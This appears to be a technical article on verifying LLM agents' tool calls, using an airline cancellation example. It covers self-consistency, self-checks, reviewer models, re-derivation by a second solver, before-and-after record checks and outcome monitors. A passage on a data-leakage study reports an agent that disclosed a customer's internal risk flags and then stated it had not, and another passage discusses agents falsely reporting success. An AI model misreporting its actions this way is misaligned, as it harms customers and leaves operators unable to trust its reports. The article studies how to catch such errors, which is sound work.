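Other differences are harder to standardise. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models ten times on each of 19 simulated office tasks. Agreement between runs on tool arguments had no detectable link with success, partly because agents harmlessly varied the wording of emails and search queries. Agreement on which tools to use, and in what order, was linked with success. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time in the half of cases where this agreement was higher, and 61.2% in the other half.

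For the airline, this suggests comparing booking references and refund amounts while ignoring free-text notes. Comparing only the sequence of tools would miss the Friday error, because both cancellations use the same tool.

### Doubt that disappears before the call

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can settle which action they take. Once a model has written "the booking to cancel is PL9C2W", the tokens it copies into the call will have probabilities close to 1, even if reasoning again would have led it to Thursday's booking.

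*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found this pattern on multiple-choice science questions, not tool calls. Qwen2.5-7B answered 198 questions 64 times each. Even when an answer differed from the model's most common one for that question, the model typically gave the chosen letter more than 700 million times the probability of the next best. Among attempts at the same question, this margin didn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Averaging uncertainty over the whole response didn't help either, because most of its tokens reflect fluent phrasing and have little to do with the choice.

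If tool calls behave the same way, a harness should resample the reasoning along with the call. Repeated sampling might then have an advantage that couldn't have shown up in the tests by Ye and colleagues, because their models wrote calls without reasoning first.

Resampling only the last step leaves earlier mistakes in place. If the agent looked up the wrong customer three steps ago, every new sample starts from that customer's bookings. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that confidence can be accurate at each step and still give a poor estimate of whether the whole run will succeed, because errors at different steps are linked. Repeating the run from the beginning would resample the earlier steps too, but the writes would have to go to a simulator.

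Asking the agent how confident it is works poorly, although it would be simpler. In the experiments by Lin, Lan and colleagues, with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) asked three models to rate their answers from 0 to 100. The ratings detected failures with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, close to guessing, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement between repeated runs.

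Training can also make a confidence score less useful. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to decide whether to call a tool, answer directly, ask for information or decline. They measured its uncertainty by perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability of the tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions, improved the model's decisions but made perplexity less useful for identifying the wrong ones. The overlap between the perplexity scores of right and wrong decisions rose from 34.5% to 70.2%. Adding a reward for keeping those scores apart brought the overlap back to 35.3% and raised accuracy further.

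This evidence comes from one small model, but an operator should still retest a confidence check whenever the model changes, because a threshold that worked for the old version may miss more errors in the new one.

### When the model is wrong every time

Suppose the model consistently misreads "cancel my flight on Thursday and keep the one on Friday". All ten samples cancel Friday's flight, so the entropy is zero, and the token probabilities are high. The harness therefore measures high confidence in a wrong call.

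The model doesn't have to be completely certain for this to happen. If each sample independently has a 95% chance of picking Friday's booking, all ten will agree on it about 60% of the time, and three samples would agree on it 86% of the time. Voting can also make an error more likely. If each sample has a 70% chance of being wrong, at least six of ten will choose the wrong booking 85% of the time.

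In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models on trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if the original answer was wrong and 15 new samples all meant the same thing. As Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Checking whether repeated answers agree may therefore catch a smaller share of a better model's errors.

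Detection was much worse on self-consistent errors. The AUROC for entropy was 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.36–0.54 on self-consistent ones. Much of that drop follows from the definition, since the samples agree on self-consistent errors. The result for token probabilities is more informative because the definition doesn't require them to be high. Their AUROC fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63, so switching from repeated samples to this single-call score doesn't solve the problem.

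When a model is asked a hard question repeatedly, its most common answer is often wrong. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analysed GPT-4.1's repeated answers to graduate-level science questions and found that the most common answer was wrong in 42% to 60% of runs. A fixed preference for particular wrong answers could account for 81% to 93% of the agreement in those runs, so each new sample mostly repeated that preference and added little independent evidence.

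Bahuguna found that voting among 64 samples lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Overall accuracy still rose by about three to four percentage points because the gains on other questions were larger. On the questions where the samples agreed most, the majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both models are small, and the questions were chosen for their difficulty, so these rates don't apply to routine bookings.

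Mehta studied agents that used tools only to search documents and answer questions. Four models attempted 200 questions ten times each. Of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors, 61% came on questions where it followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude was more accurate than Llama, but a larger share of its errors were repeatable. The real share of repeatable errors may be lower, because on the hardest questions about 30% of the apparent ones were right answers in a form the automatic marking didn't recognise.

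Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised Claude's accuracy from 81.5% to 87.8% but withheld 38% of the answers. By these figures, wrong answers fell from 18.5% to about 7.5% of all questions, so the rule withheld roughly six in ten wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same rule withheld 35% of answers and raised accuracy by only about one point.

There is less evidence on tool calls. Broecker and colleagues describe a model that was asked to average a list of decimal numbers but supplied whole numbers in all five calls, and their filter let the error through. In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's calendar tasks, the agents that nearly always picked the wrong event would mostly have repeated the mistake if asked again. Neither function-calling study includes a count of unanimous wrong calls, so there is not yet a rate for bookings or payments to compare with the rates from question answering.

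Self-consistent errors are often specific to one model, which is a reason to ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

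## Having a second model review the call or work it out afresh

Asking the same model again can't expose a mistake it makes every time, but a different checker, or one that works from different information, might. Suppose a customer wants Thursday's flight cancelled, and the airline agent proposes to cancel PL9C2W, which is Friday's booking. In a self-check, the agent looks over its own work. In a review, a separate model judges the proposed call. In re-derivation, a second solver works out the right call from the request and the records without seeing the agent's, and the harness compares the two.

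| | Self-check | Review | Re-derivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The agent | A separate model | A separate model |
| Sees the proposed call | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sees the agent's reasoning | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Sees the request and records | Yes | Only if the harness supplies them | Yes |
| Produces | A verdict, often with a repair | A verdict | A call to compare with the agent's |

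A reviewer has the easier job because it only has to decide whether one booking is right, but a plausible call can bias it. After reading "cancel PL9C2W", it may look for reasons why that booking fits. A second solver chooses between the two bookings without seeing the agent's call, but its call may differ from the agent's even when both are acceptable.

### An agent checking its own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured self-checking in ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. Each agent tried 89 tasks, such as completing an unfinished mathematical proof, three times each. Three language models located the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues then replayed the run up to that point and applied the benchmark's own tests to find out whether the solution was already correct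 before the agent checked it.

The agents checked 99.53% of their solutions by gathering outside evidence, such as by running the program or inspecting a file. When a check reported an error, there was one 92.65% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct.

The last figure is so low partly because most first solutions were wrong. Out of 1,000 typical solutions, about 320 were right and 680 wrong. The checks passed roughly 290 of the right ones and 260 of the wrong ones, so just over half of the solutions that passed were right. If an agent were right 95% of the time and its checks passed the same proportions of right and wrong solutions, about 98% of the solutions that passed would be right, but the checks would still miss about four in ten of its errors.

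| Model | First solutions correct | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% |

The stronger models detected a smaller share of their own errors than the small Qwen model did. Their remaining errors are probably harder to see. Any test reveals a missing file, but an agent that has misread the task tends to write tests that contain the same misreading.

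The detection rate is approximate. It covers only the first round of checks, so a later round may have caught more errors. An error also counts as detected if a check's output revealed it, even when the agent didn't notice at first. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, the three labelling models agreed with the human labels 77% to 87% of the time.

Self-checking was still worth doing in these tasks. The agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected, and average success rose from 31.9% for first solutions to 57.3% at the end of the run. But they worked in a sandbox, where they could test a solution and try again. An airline agent that cancels first and checks afterwards may find that somebody else has taken the seat. It would have to check before the call, and looking up the date of PL9C2W again would be more useful than rereading its own plan.

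### Showing the call to a reviewer

*Gecko* includes a review step for errors that a schema can't detect. In one example, a tool's description asks for a stock ticker such as AAPL and the agent supplies "Apple Inc.", which is valid text. The system caught 71% of such errors with GPT-4o as the reviewer, 69% with GPT-4.1-nano and 63% with Qwen-2.5-7B. None of the three rejected a correct argument.

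These are older models, and the instructions probably also held the numbers down. The published prompt tells the reviewer to treat an argument as valid when in doubt, which makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. It also tells the reviewer to judge each argument against the tool's schema, although *Gecko* describes the reviewer as receiving the user's task as well. Without the task, a reviewer couldn't tell whether PL9C2W or RX4T7L was correct.

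*Hybrid Inspection and Task-Based Access Control in Zero-Trust Agentic AI* (El Helou, Ryder and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer with the opposite gap, since it checks the choice of tool but not the arguments. One model summarizes the task from the conversation, and another decides whether the requested tool suits that task, using only the tool's name and description. This is a sensible way to stop an agent from getting access it doesn't need, but `cancel_booking` suits the task "cancel Thursday's flight" even if the agent picks the wrong booking. A separate check compares the arguments the application sends with those the model generated. It catches software that tampers with a call, but it would pass a wrong value that came from the model.

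A reviewer therefore needs the request, the full call and the relevant records, and probably the agent's earlier lookups too. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured the effect of missing evidence in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* They showed seven models the records of agent runs for which the correct verdict was known, then hid part of each record and counted how many of the models' correct verdicts became wrong or unusable.

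| What they hid | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| The steps inside a combined action | 31.0% |
| The work of another agent to which the first had delegated | 30.9% |
| Older history, replaced by a short marker | 20.3% |

Restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. Simply repeating the judgement recovered fewer, so chance variation between attempts doesn't explain the whole loss. The runs being judged were already complete, but a reviewer of proposed calls can miss the same evidence. If a tool finds two bookings for a customer and another agent cancels one, a reviewer who sees only the hand-over won't know about the other booking.

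Reviewers told only to give a verdict were more often wrong, while those told to identify their evidence first more often gave no verdict. That caution has no benefit if the harness treats a missing verdict as approval.

*Gecko* also has a two-stage judge. It first turns the request and the policy into a checklist, then compares the agent's calls and their results with that checklist. For a cancellation or a payment, the checklist must include an item checking that the agent changed only what the user asked it to change. Because the checklist is written first, the judge interprets the request before it sees the agent's interpretation. On multi-step tasks with real tool output, this judge recognised 87.5% of failed solutions and 96.7% of successful ones.

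*Gecko* lets an agent rehearse a task in a simulator up to three more times after a failure, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on those tasks from 61.0% to 72.0%. Accuracy was still 70.5% without the argument checks, but it fell to 61.5% without feedback from the judge, which compares the whole attempt with the request. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on that comparison. The gain may be smaller for a current model, since GPT-5.5 went from 86.0% to 88.0% on the τ²-bench airline tasks.

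### Working out the call again

Re-derivation goes a step further than committing first, because the second solver never sees the agent's attempt. For a single write, it could work as follows.

1. The harness intercepts the agent's call and holds it.
2. It gives the second solver the customer's messages, the tool definitions, the written policy and read access to the records. It withholds the proposed call and the agent's reasoning.
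3. The second solver does its own lookups. It then returns a call, a question for the customer, or the answer that no call is needed. The harness doesn't run this call.
4. Ordinary code compares the two calls and either releases the agent's or keeps holding it.

The second solver should do its own lookups, because if it were given the agent's results it would inherit any mistake in them, as a resampled call does. This is safe as long as the solver can't write. *Gecko* used the same split in its airline tests, with real lookups and simulated writes, and half of the 12 tools were read-only.

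In a conversation, it can be hard to hide the agent's choice from the second model. Suppose the agent has asked, "Shall I cancel PL9C2W?" and the customer has answered, "Yes, go ahead." The answer means nothing without the question, but the question reveals the agent's choice. One solution is to have the second model work out the call before the agent asks for confirmation, using only the customer's messages up to that point. Otherwise, the second model will see which booking the agent proposed and will be reviewing that choice rather than working out the call afresh.

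#### Comparing the two calls

*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) describes a method for a similar comparison. In its simulated shop, a model plays the customer and, with each message, writes down the tool calls it expects the shopping agent to make. The evaluator sorts the expected and actual calls by tool name and accepts any pair whose arguments match exactly. A model judges only the pairs that use the same tool with different arguments and the unexpected calls.

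They use the results to grade finished conversations, with a score for each turn of

```
score = matched calls / (expected calls + penalty for extra calls)
```

An unjustified extra change to the shopping cart lowers the score more than an unnecessary search does. An expected call that the agent never made also lowers the score, so the method covers omissions. To catch omissions, the airline would also have to run the second solver at the end of each turn, even when the agent proposes nothing.

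A harness that has to decide whether to release one call needs a simpler result than a score:

```
def compare(proposed, rederived, db):
    if rederived == ASK:
        return "ask the customer"
    if canonical(proposed) == canonical(rederived):
        return "run"
    if effect(proposed, db) == effect(rederived, db):
        return "run"
    return "hold"
```

The `canonical` function puts each call into a standard form, as in an agreement check, and drops the free-text reason for a cancellation. It shouldn't drop the text of an email, because that text is part of the action. The `effect` function runs each call on a copy of the database and lists the records that change, so calls to different tools match if they make the same changes.

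For the Friday cancellation, a second solver that reads the request correctly returns RX4T7L. Both the reference and the affected records differ from those in the agent's call, so the harness holds the call.

When a task takes several calls, the harness has to compare complete sequences. If the agent changes a booking while the second solver makes a new one and cancels the old one, the records differ after one call each but may match once both have finished.

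#### When several calls are right

Suppose a customer writes, "Move me to any flight on Saturday morning." The agent picks the 8:00 flight and the second solver picks the 9:30. Both choices are right, but the two calls have different arguments and different effects.

The second solver can avoid this false alarm by returning conditions, such as "same customer, same route, departs on Saturday before noon", instead of a single call. Code can then test the agent's call against the conditions, as in a state check.

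Another way is to send only the mismatches to a reviewer, which sees the request and both calls and judges whether the agent's call is acceptable. Calls that match run without review. The reviewer will clear many harmless differences, but also some real errors that the comparison had caught.

If the request is ambiguous, the second solver should return a question, and the harness should pass that question to the customer even if the solver's guess would have matched the agent's.

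### When both models read the same wrong data

A fresh attempt doesn't help if it starts from the same false information. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this by altering what a tool returned to an agent but not the underlying data. In one task, the agent had to find the store with the highest revenue. The correct answer was Store B with $450,000, but the altered output gave Store A with the same amount. The number was plausible and no error appeared, so an agent could discover the swap only by checking the original rows.

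Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 118 such tasks under four setups. In one, the fresh second attempt, the model started again without seeing its first answer, and the second answer replaced the first. In another, the informed check, the second attempt received the first answer as an untrusted claim to test against the data. A further version added a general checklist of points such as units, filters and matching names to values. Two people also scored a separate set of runs on 20 tasks.

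| Arrangement | Correct on 118 tasks, scored by program | Correct on 20 tasks, scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 80% |
| Fresh second attempt | 100% | 100% |
| Informed check | 90% | 100% |
| Informed check with checklist | 97% | 95% |

The results are good evidence that a second look helps, but they don't settle whether the second model should see the first answer. The first column suggests that seeing it makes the check worse, but the second column casts doubt on this. On those 20 tasks, the scoring program gave the informed check only 80% because it marked some correct answers wrong. People scored the informed check and the fresh attempt equally.

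Both had the advantage that later lookups could return correct data, because Tao and Yin altered only one tool result in each of these runs, usually during the first attempt. A real system may not offer this advantage.

They removed that advantage in a controlled test with 24 questions about three public datasets. Every model started from altered evidence and gave a wrong first answer. When the second stage received correct evidence, fresh attempts were right all 48 times and informed checks were right 47 times out of 48. When every copy of the relevant figure was wrong, neither method was right in any of its 48 tries.

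A larger experiment altered repeated tool results with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check had returned unaltered data, though that data didn't necessarily contain what the agent needed to correct itself.

The same thing could happen at the airline. Suppose its lookup tool swaps the dates of the two flights, so that PL9C2W appears under Thursday. The agent proposes to cancel PL9C2W. A reviewer looks up the booking, sees Thursday and approves. A second solver starts from the request, finds PL9C2W under Thursday and returns the same call. All three read the request correctly but relied on the tool's wrong date, and a fourth model using the same tool would make the same mistake.

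Tao and Yin distinguish three ways a check can be independent: it can avoid copying the suspect output, make a fresh lookup, or use a different source. A second solver with its own database access does the first two. None of their original 133 tasks offered a separate source, so they couldn't test the third. The airline might compare its booking table with the ticket it issued to the customer, which would expose the swap unless the ticket came from the same faulty record.

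The extra attempt also takes time. Runs with altered data averaged 17 seconds for a single attempt, 36 with a fresh second attempt and 34 with an informed check. An airline could accept that delay more easily before a cancellation than before every lookup.

### Why different models make the same mistake

Two solvers can also make the same mistake when the data is correct. Software engineers found this problem in N-version programming, a method from the 1970s in which several teams write the same program separately and the majority output is used. The expected gains are large if the programs fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make the others more likely to fail on the same input.

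*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. When run on a million random inputs, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

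If two programs each fail 6 of 30 tests and their failures are independent, they should share 6 × 6 / 30 = 1.2 failures on average. If they share five, something is making them fail on the same tests. Both programs may be based on the same misreading of a sentence in the specification, or some inputs may be hard for any program to handle.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed an entry test. Of a million inputs, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with an expected 115.

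Many of the failures came from one geometrical mistake. Under the specification, programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Several programs calculated the circle through all three points, but for some triangles a smaller circle also contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and several agent systems.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three. One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and any two better programs could outvote it. Voting couldn't remove the geometrical mistake when two of the three programs shared it. In 32% of the groups, at least one wrong answer won the vote.

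Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared the improvement from voting with the improvement that independent failures would have produced. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt, then divided the first improvement by the second. If voting added four percentage points and independence would have added ten, the result would be 0.4.

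| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from one kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models made the biggest difference, while changing the prompt did little, so telling the same model to "act as a careful reviewer" is unlikely to make its errors much more independent. The choice of models also mattered. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the expected gain in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs such as extreme values, and agents' failures may also overlap more on requests that are hard to interpret.

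Voting with five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, but no combination of models beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, and the best pair scored 0.97. This is a reason not to let a weaker model outvote a stronger one. The weaker model can still help detect errors, because the harness can treat a disagreement as a sign of a possible error without adopting the weaker model's answer.

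Shared misunderstandings don't always produce identical outputs. Nogueira and colleagues read 34 faulty programs for one problem and found 16 different patterns of failure, most of them from the same misconception. Comparing outputs could catch many of those errors even though the programs went wrong for the same reason. A choice between two flights has far fewer possible wrong answers, so if both models misread which flight the customer wants to cancel, they will nearly always name the same booking.

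### What shared errors do to the comparison

Suppose the agent and the second solver each get 5% of calls wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only 0.25% of calls, and a comparison would catch at least 95% of the agent's errors. Now suppose that when one of them makes an error, the other makes the same error 40% of the time, and that whenever both are wrong their calls match. Out of 100 calls, the average result is:

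| | Second solver right | Second solver wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 92 run correctly | 3 false alarms |
| Agent wrong | 3 caught | 2 missed |

The agent makes five errors. The second solver repeats two of them, so those calls match and the harness runs them. The other three cause mismatches, and the harness holds those calls. The second solver also makes three errors of its own, each of which holds up a correct call. Recall is therefore 60%, precision is 50%, and the false-alarm rate is about 3% (3 of the 95 correct calls).

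The 40% is an assumption, since none of these studies measured that share for bookings or payments. Under this model, recall is one minus the share, so the comparison would catch 90% of the agent's errors if the share were 10%, and 20% if it were 80%.

If both solvers have the same error rate, half of the mismatches are false alarms, so precision is 50% however often the solvers share errors. Replacing the agent's call with the second solver's at every mismatch would fix three calls and spoil three others, leaving the number of wrong calls unchanged. The harness needs new information to settle a disagreement, such as an answer from the customer.

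A weaker second solver mainly adds false alarms. If it got 15% of calls wrong but still repeated only two of the agent's five errors, the comparison would again catch three, but it would also delay 13 correct calls, and precision would fall to 19%.

A reviewer that sees only the mismatches can reduce that burden, but some errors that the mismatches exposed will get through. Suppose the reviewer detects 61% of wrong calls and passes 90% of right ones, roughly the rates that Luo and colleagues found for self-checks. With two equally good solvers, false alarms per 100 calls would fall from three to 0.3, and errors caught would fall from three to about 1.8. The system would miss 3.2 of the agent's five errors, and about six in seven of its alarms would be real.

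## Checking what the action did

An outcome check runs after a call and tests what the call returned or changed. It can find errors that inspecting the proposed call would not reveal, because a correct call can still go wrong inside the tool. For example, the airline's system might cancel the customer's return trip along with Thursday's flight, or report success without changing anything.

After a lookup, the harness has to check whether the agent can rely on the answer. After a write, it has to check whether the right records changed and whether any others changed too. A wrong lookup does no damage until the agent acts on it, so the harness can still hold the answer back, but a wrong write has already taken effect by the time the outcome check runs.

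### Comparing the records before and after a write

A full check of a write has five steps.

1. Before the call runs, the harness writes down the change it expects.
2. It records the current state of every record the call could affect.
3. It runs the call and records the state again.
4. It lists all the differences and compares them with the expected change.
5. It confirms the result with a source the agent doesn't control, such as the payment provider's own record of a refund.

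For the customer who wants to cancel Thursday's flight and keep Friday's, the first four steps could look like this:

```
expected = {"RX4T7L.status": ("confirmed", "cancelled")}

before = snapshot(db)
run(call)
after = snapshot(db)

if changes(before, after) != expected:
    raise_alarm()
```

If the agent cancels PL9C2W, the comparison finds two errors, a missing change to Thursday's booking and an unwanted change to Friday's. A test that only looked for a cancelled booking would pass.

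Whether the check catches a mistake depends on where the expected change came from. If the harness builds it from the agent's call or from the agent's stated plan, it will include any misreading of the request. An agent that wrongly changes Friday's booking will also name Friday's booking in its plan, so the wrong action will pass.

| Source of the expected change | Expected | Actual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
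| The customer's request, read correctly | RX4T7L cancelled | PL9C2W cancelled | alarm |
| The agent's own plan | PL9C2W cancelled | PL9C2W cancelled | pass |

If the outcome check compares the result with the agent's own target, it shows that the tool carried out the call, but not whether the call was right. Testing the agent's choice requires a target from another source, such as a date the customer picked or a call that a second model worked out separately. Both are available before the write, when the harness can still block it. The outcome check is therefore mainly useful for catching errors in how the tool carried out the call and actions the agent never took. For example, if the expected changes for a conversation include a $240 refund and the records show none at the end, the check catches the omission.

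The expected change also needs to be specified in enough detail. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the example of recording an invoice. A check that the row exists will pass a row with half its fields missing, so the paper's check also compares the invoice number and amount with those in the agent's call. It would still pass an invoice that the agent had recorded for the wrong amount.

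Checking that nothing else changed is harder, and many tests skip it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) searched the logs of agents doing tasks that only asked for information, so any write was unrequested. An agent that typed commands made such writes on 9 of 465 tasks, and one that used a fixed set of tools did so on 2 of 466. The log search also found that the first agent made duplicate writes on 2 of 200 tasks, which the benchmark's own tests couldn't detect. These rates are low, and each stray write in the benchmark affected only one record, but in a business system with automatic rules, one write can trigger several more.

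The snapshot therefore has to cover more than the booking named in the call. In a busy database it will also pick up other people's changes, so the harness needs a log showing which call made each change. Otherwise the harness will raise a false alarm whenever another customer books a seat.

### Confirming the result without the agent

The agent's own account can't serve as the confirmation in step five. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three agents for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. In one task, a customer with internal risk flags on file asked for a refund. The agent worked out that it had to refer the case to a supervisor, told the customer about the flags anyway, and then reported that it had not revealed them. Baek and colleagues score whether an email leaked information by reading the arguments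 of the call that sent it, which the agent can't revise afterwards.

A log of tool calls is good evidence of what the agent asked for, but the tool may have done something different. Checking the ticketing system or asking the customer would better confirm a booking.

In Advani's data, false successes were much rarer in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench than in airline and retail, which suggests that a customer who can check the agent's work may make a large difference. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gives tools to both the agent and the simulated telecom customer. According to *InfoPO* (2026), which uses the benchmark for training, the customer's tools include a status bar check and a speed test, while airline and retail customers can only talk. If a telecom agent announces that the mobile data works but the speed test fails, the customer can tell the agent, whereas an airline customer has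 no way to look up her booking.

That explanation is plausible, but one domain can't establish it, because telecom differs from the other two in several ways at once.

- **The tasks.** A program assembles the telecom tasks from small components, and the tools and the visible state of the phone constrain how the simulated customer behaves.
- **The answer key.** *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on model training, notes that a later release of the benchmark fixed more than 75 airline and retail tasks and left telecom as it was. If Advani's runs used the unfixed tasks, an agent that did the job properly and reported as much could have counted as a false success.
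- **The wording.** Advani's labels depend on completion phrases, and a telecom agent often talks the customer through changing a setting, so it has fewer occasions to write that a refund "has been processed".

A fair test would change only the customer's ability to check. Researchers could give the airline customer a tool that displays her bookings, take the diagnostic tools away from the telecom customer, and keep the tasks and the grading the same.

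An airline doesn't need to wait for that experiment. After every change, its booking system, rather than the agent, could send the customer a message such as "Cancelled: Friday 11 December. Still confirmed: Thursday 10 December." Only she knows for certain which flight she meant, so she could catch a mistake if she reads the message in time.

### Calls that succeed but return an error

A tool call can also succeed but appear to have failed. Suppose the agent issues a $240 refund and the payment system pays it, but the reply gets lost. The agent receives a timeout and tries again. Both calls pass every standard check, but the customer receives $480 instead of $240.

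| What happened | What the agent receives | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| The refund went through and the reply was lost | timeout | leave it alone |
| The refund never went through | timeout | try again |

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, argues that a better model can't solve this by reasoning, since the two situations look identical to the agent but call for opposite actions. The harness can tell them apart by checking whether the refund exists, or it can make retrying safe in both cases, usually with an idempotency key. This identifier stays the same across attempts so the server can ignore repeats.

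Mansoor and colleagues combined the two. After an unclear reply, their harness waits briefly and then checks whether the intended change is in the records. If it is, the harness reports success and doesn't repeat the call. If it isn't, the harness repeats the call with the same key. If the verdict is "unknown", the harness waits and checks again, because some systems take a while to show a change they have already made.

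They tested this in a simulator with one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed writes and conflicts at three frequencies, with 25 runs for each combination.

| Task | Frequency of faults | Runs with duplicate effects, plain retry | Runs with duplicate effects, check before retry |
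|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer | medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer | high | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice | low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice | medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice | high | 76% | 20% |

The drop is large at every level, although with so few runs, the low and medium results for the customer task narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The comparison also slightly favors the method, because the plain agent was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. The keys may therefore account for some of the difference.

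A separate run on the customer task compared the effects of checking and retrying. Plain retrying succeeded about 58% of the time, checking first and then retrying about 72%, and checking without ever retrying about 80%. Duplicates fell from 42% with plain retrying to 28% with both and 20% with checking alone. Most of the improvement came from the check, and each retry added another chance of a fault.

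In the main experiment, the checking agent reached the right final state in every high-fault run of the customer task, but a fifth of those runs contained a duplicate effect. A test of the final state can miss a second welcome message or a second refund, so the harness should also count effects.

Wang tested three model families on six kinds of task, and the results support the same conclusion. Interfaces that made repeated actions safe or tied a write to the current version of a record cut duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points. Checking the result of an action cut false final reports by an average of 27.8 points, but the reduction varied widely between models.

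### Learning what a normal result looks like

All these checks assume that lookups return correct results, but Li and Guo's tests of live services showed that they sometimes don't. A false result can lead a check to approve a mistaken write or lead an agent to make a new mistake.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that learns rules, called contracts, about each tool's results from runs in which nothing went wrong. The software keeps a rule only if it held in every clean example and enough examples support it. From 400 clean runs, it derived 15,041 rules in under two seconds without calling a model.

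| Rule learned from clean results | Result that breaks it |
|---|---|
| `flight_number` matches the number in the call | The tool returns a different flight |
| `price_usd` is above zero | A negative price |
| `celsius_now` is a whole number | Text in place of a number |
| `currency` is one of the values seen before | An unfamiliar code |

Other rules check for missing fields, dates out of order, and sums that don't add up. When a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes the result on unchanged but attaches a warning, which the agent can ignore. The warning names the field, gives the expected and observed values, and lists tools the agent could use to get the information again.

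Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the warnings on 80 difficult tasks from ToolMaze, a benchmark that corrupts tool results without raising an error. Across four models, the share of completed tasks rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. A fifth model went from 5 completed tasks to 20. On τ-bench's retail tasks, completion rose by 14 points for one model and 12 for another. Nearly all of the first model's gain came from tasks with corrupted order statuses, where it completed 20 of 50 with the warning and 6 without. When the fault was a payment total that didn't add up, that model completed 35 of 50 tasks with or without the warning.

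The list of alternative tools mattered more than the diagnosis. In a later experiment, Panthi and Abdelfattah attached a general caution to every result. When the caution included the list, agents completed 43 of 114 tasks. Without the list they completed 30, about the same as the 29 they completed with no warning. Describing the exact violation did no better than a general caution, though the test was too small to rule out a moderate difference. An operator's warning should therefore include another way to get the answer.

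On the benchmark's own faults, the monitor flagged 79.6% of the corrupted results and 1.39% of the clean ones. Someone who hadn't seen the rules also wrote faults modelled on the production incidents that Wu collected, and the monitor flagged about 46% of those. It caught 25 of 30 errors in structured values, but only 6 of 27 inside plausible text and 1 of 9 faults that substituted a reference number. The monitor didn't improve completion on these tasks, most of which the agents finished anyway. Where the corrupted value could be traced, it reached a later call or the final answer in about one run in five, and roughly two-thirds of those runs still passed the benchmark's test.

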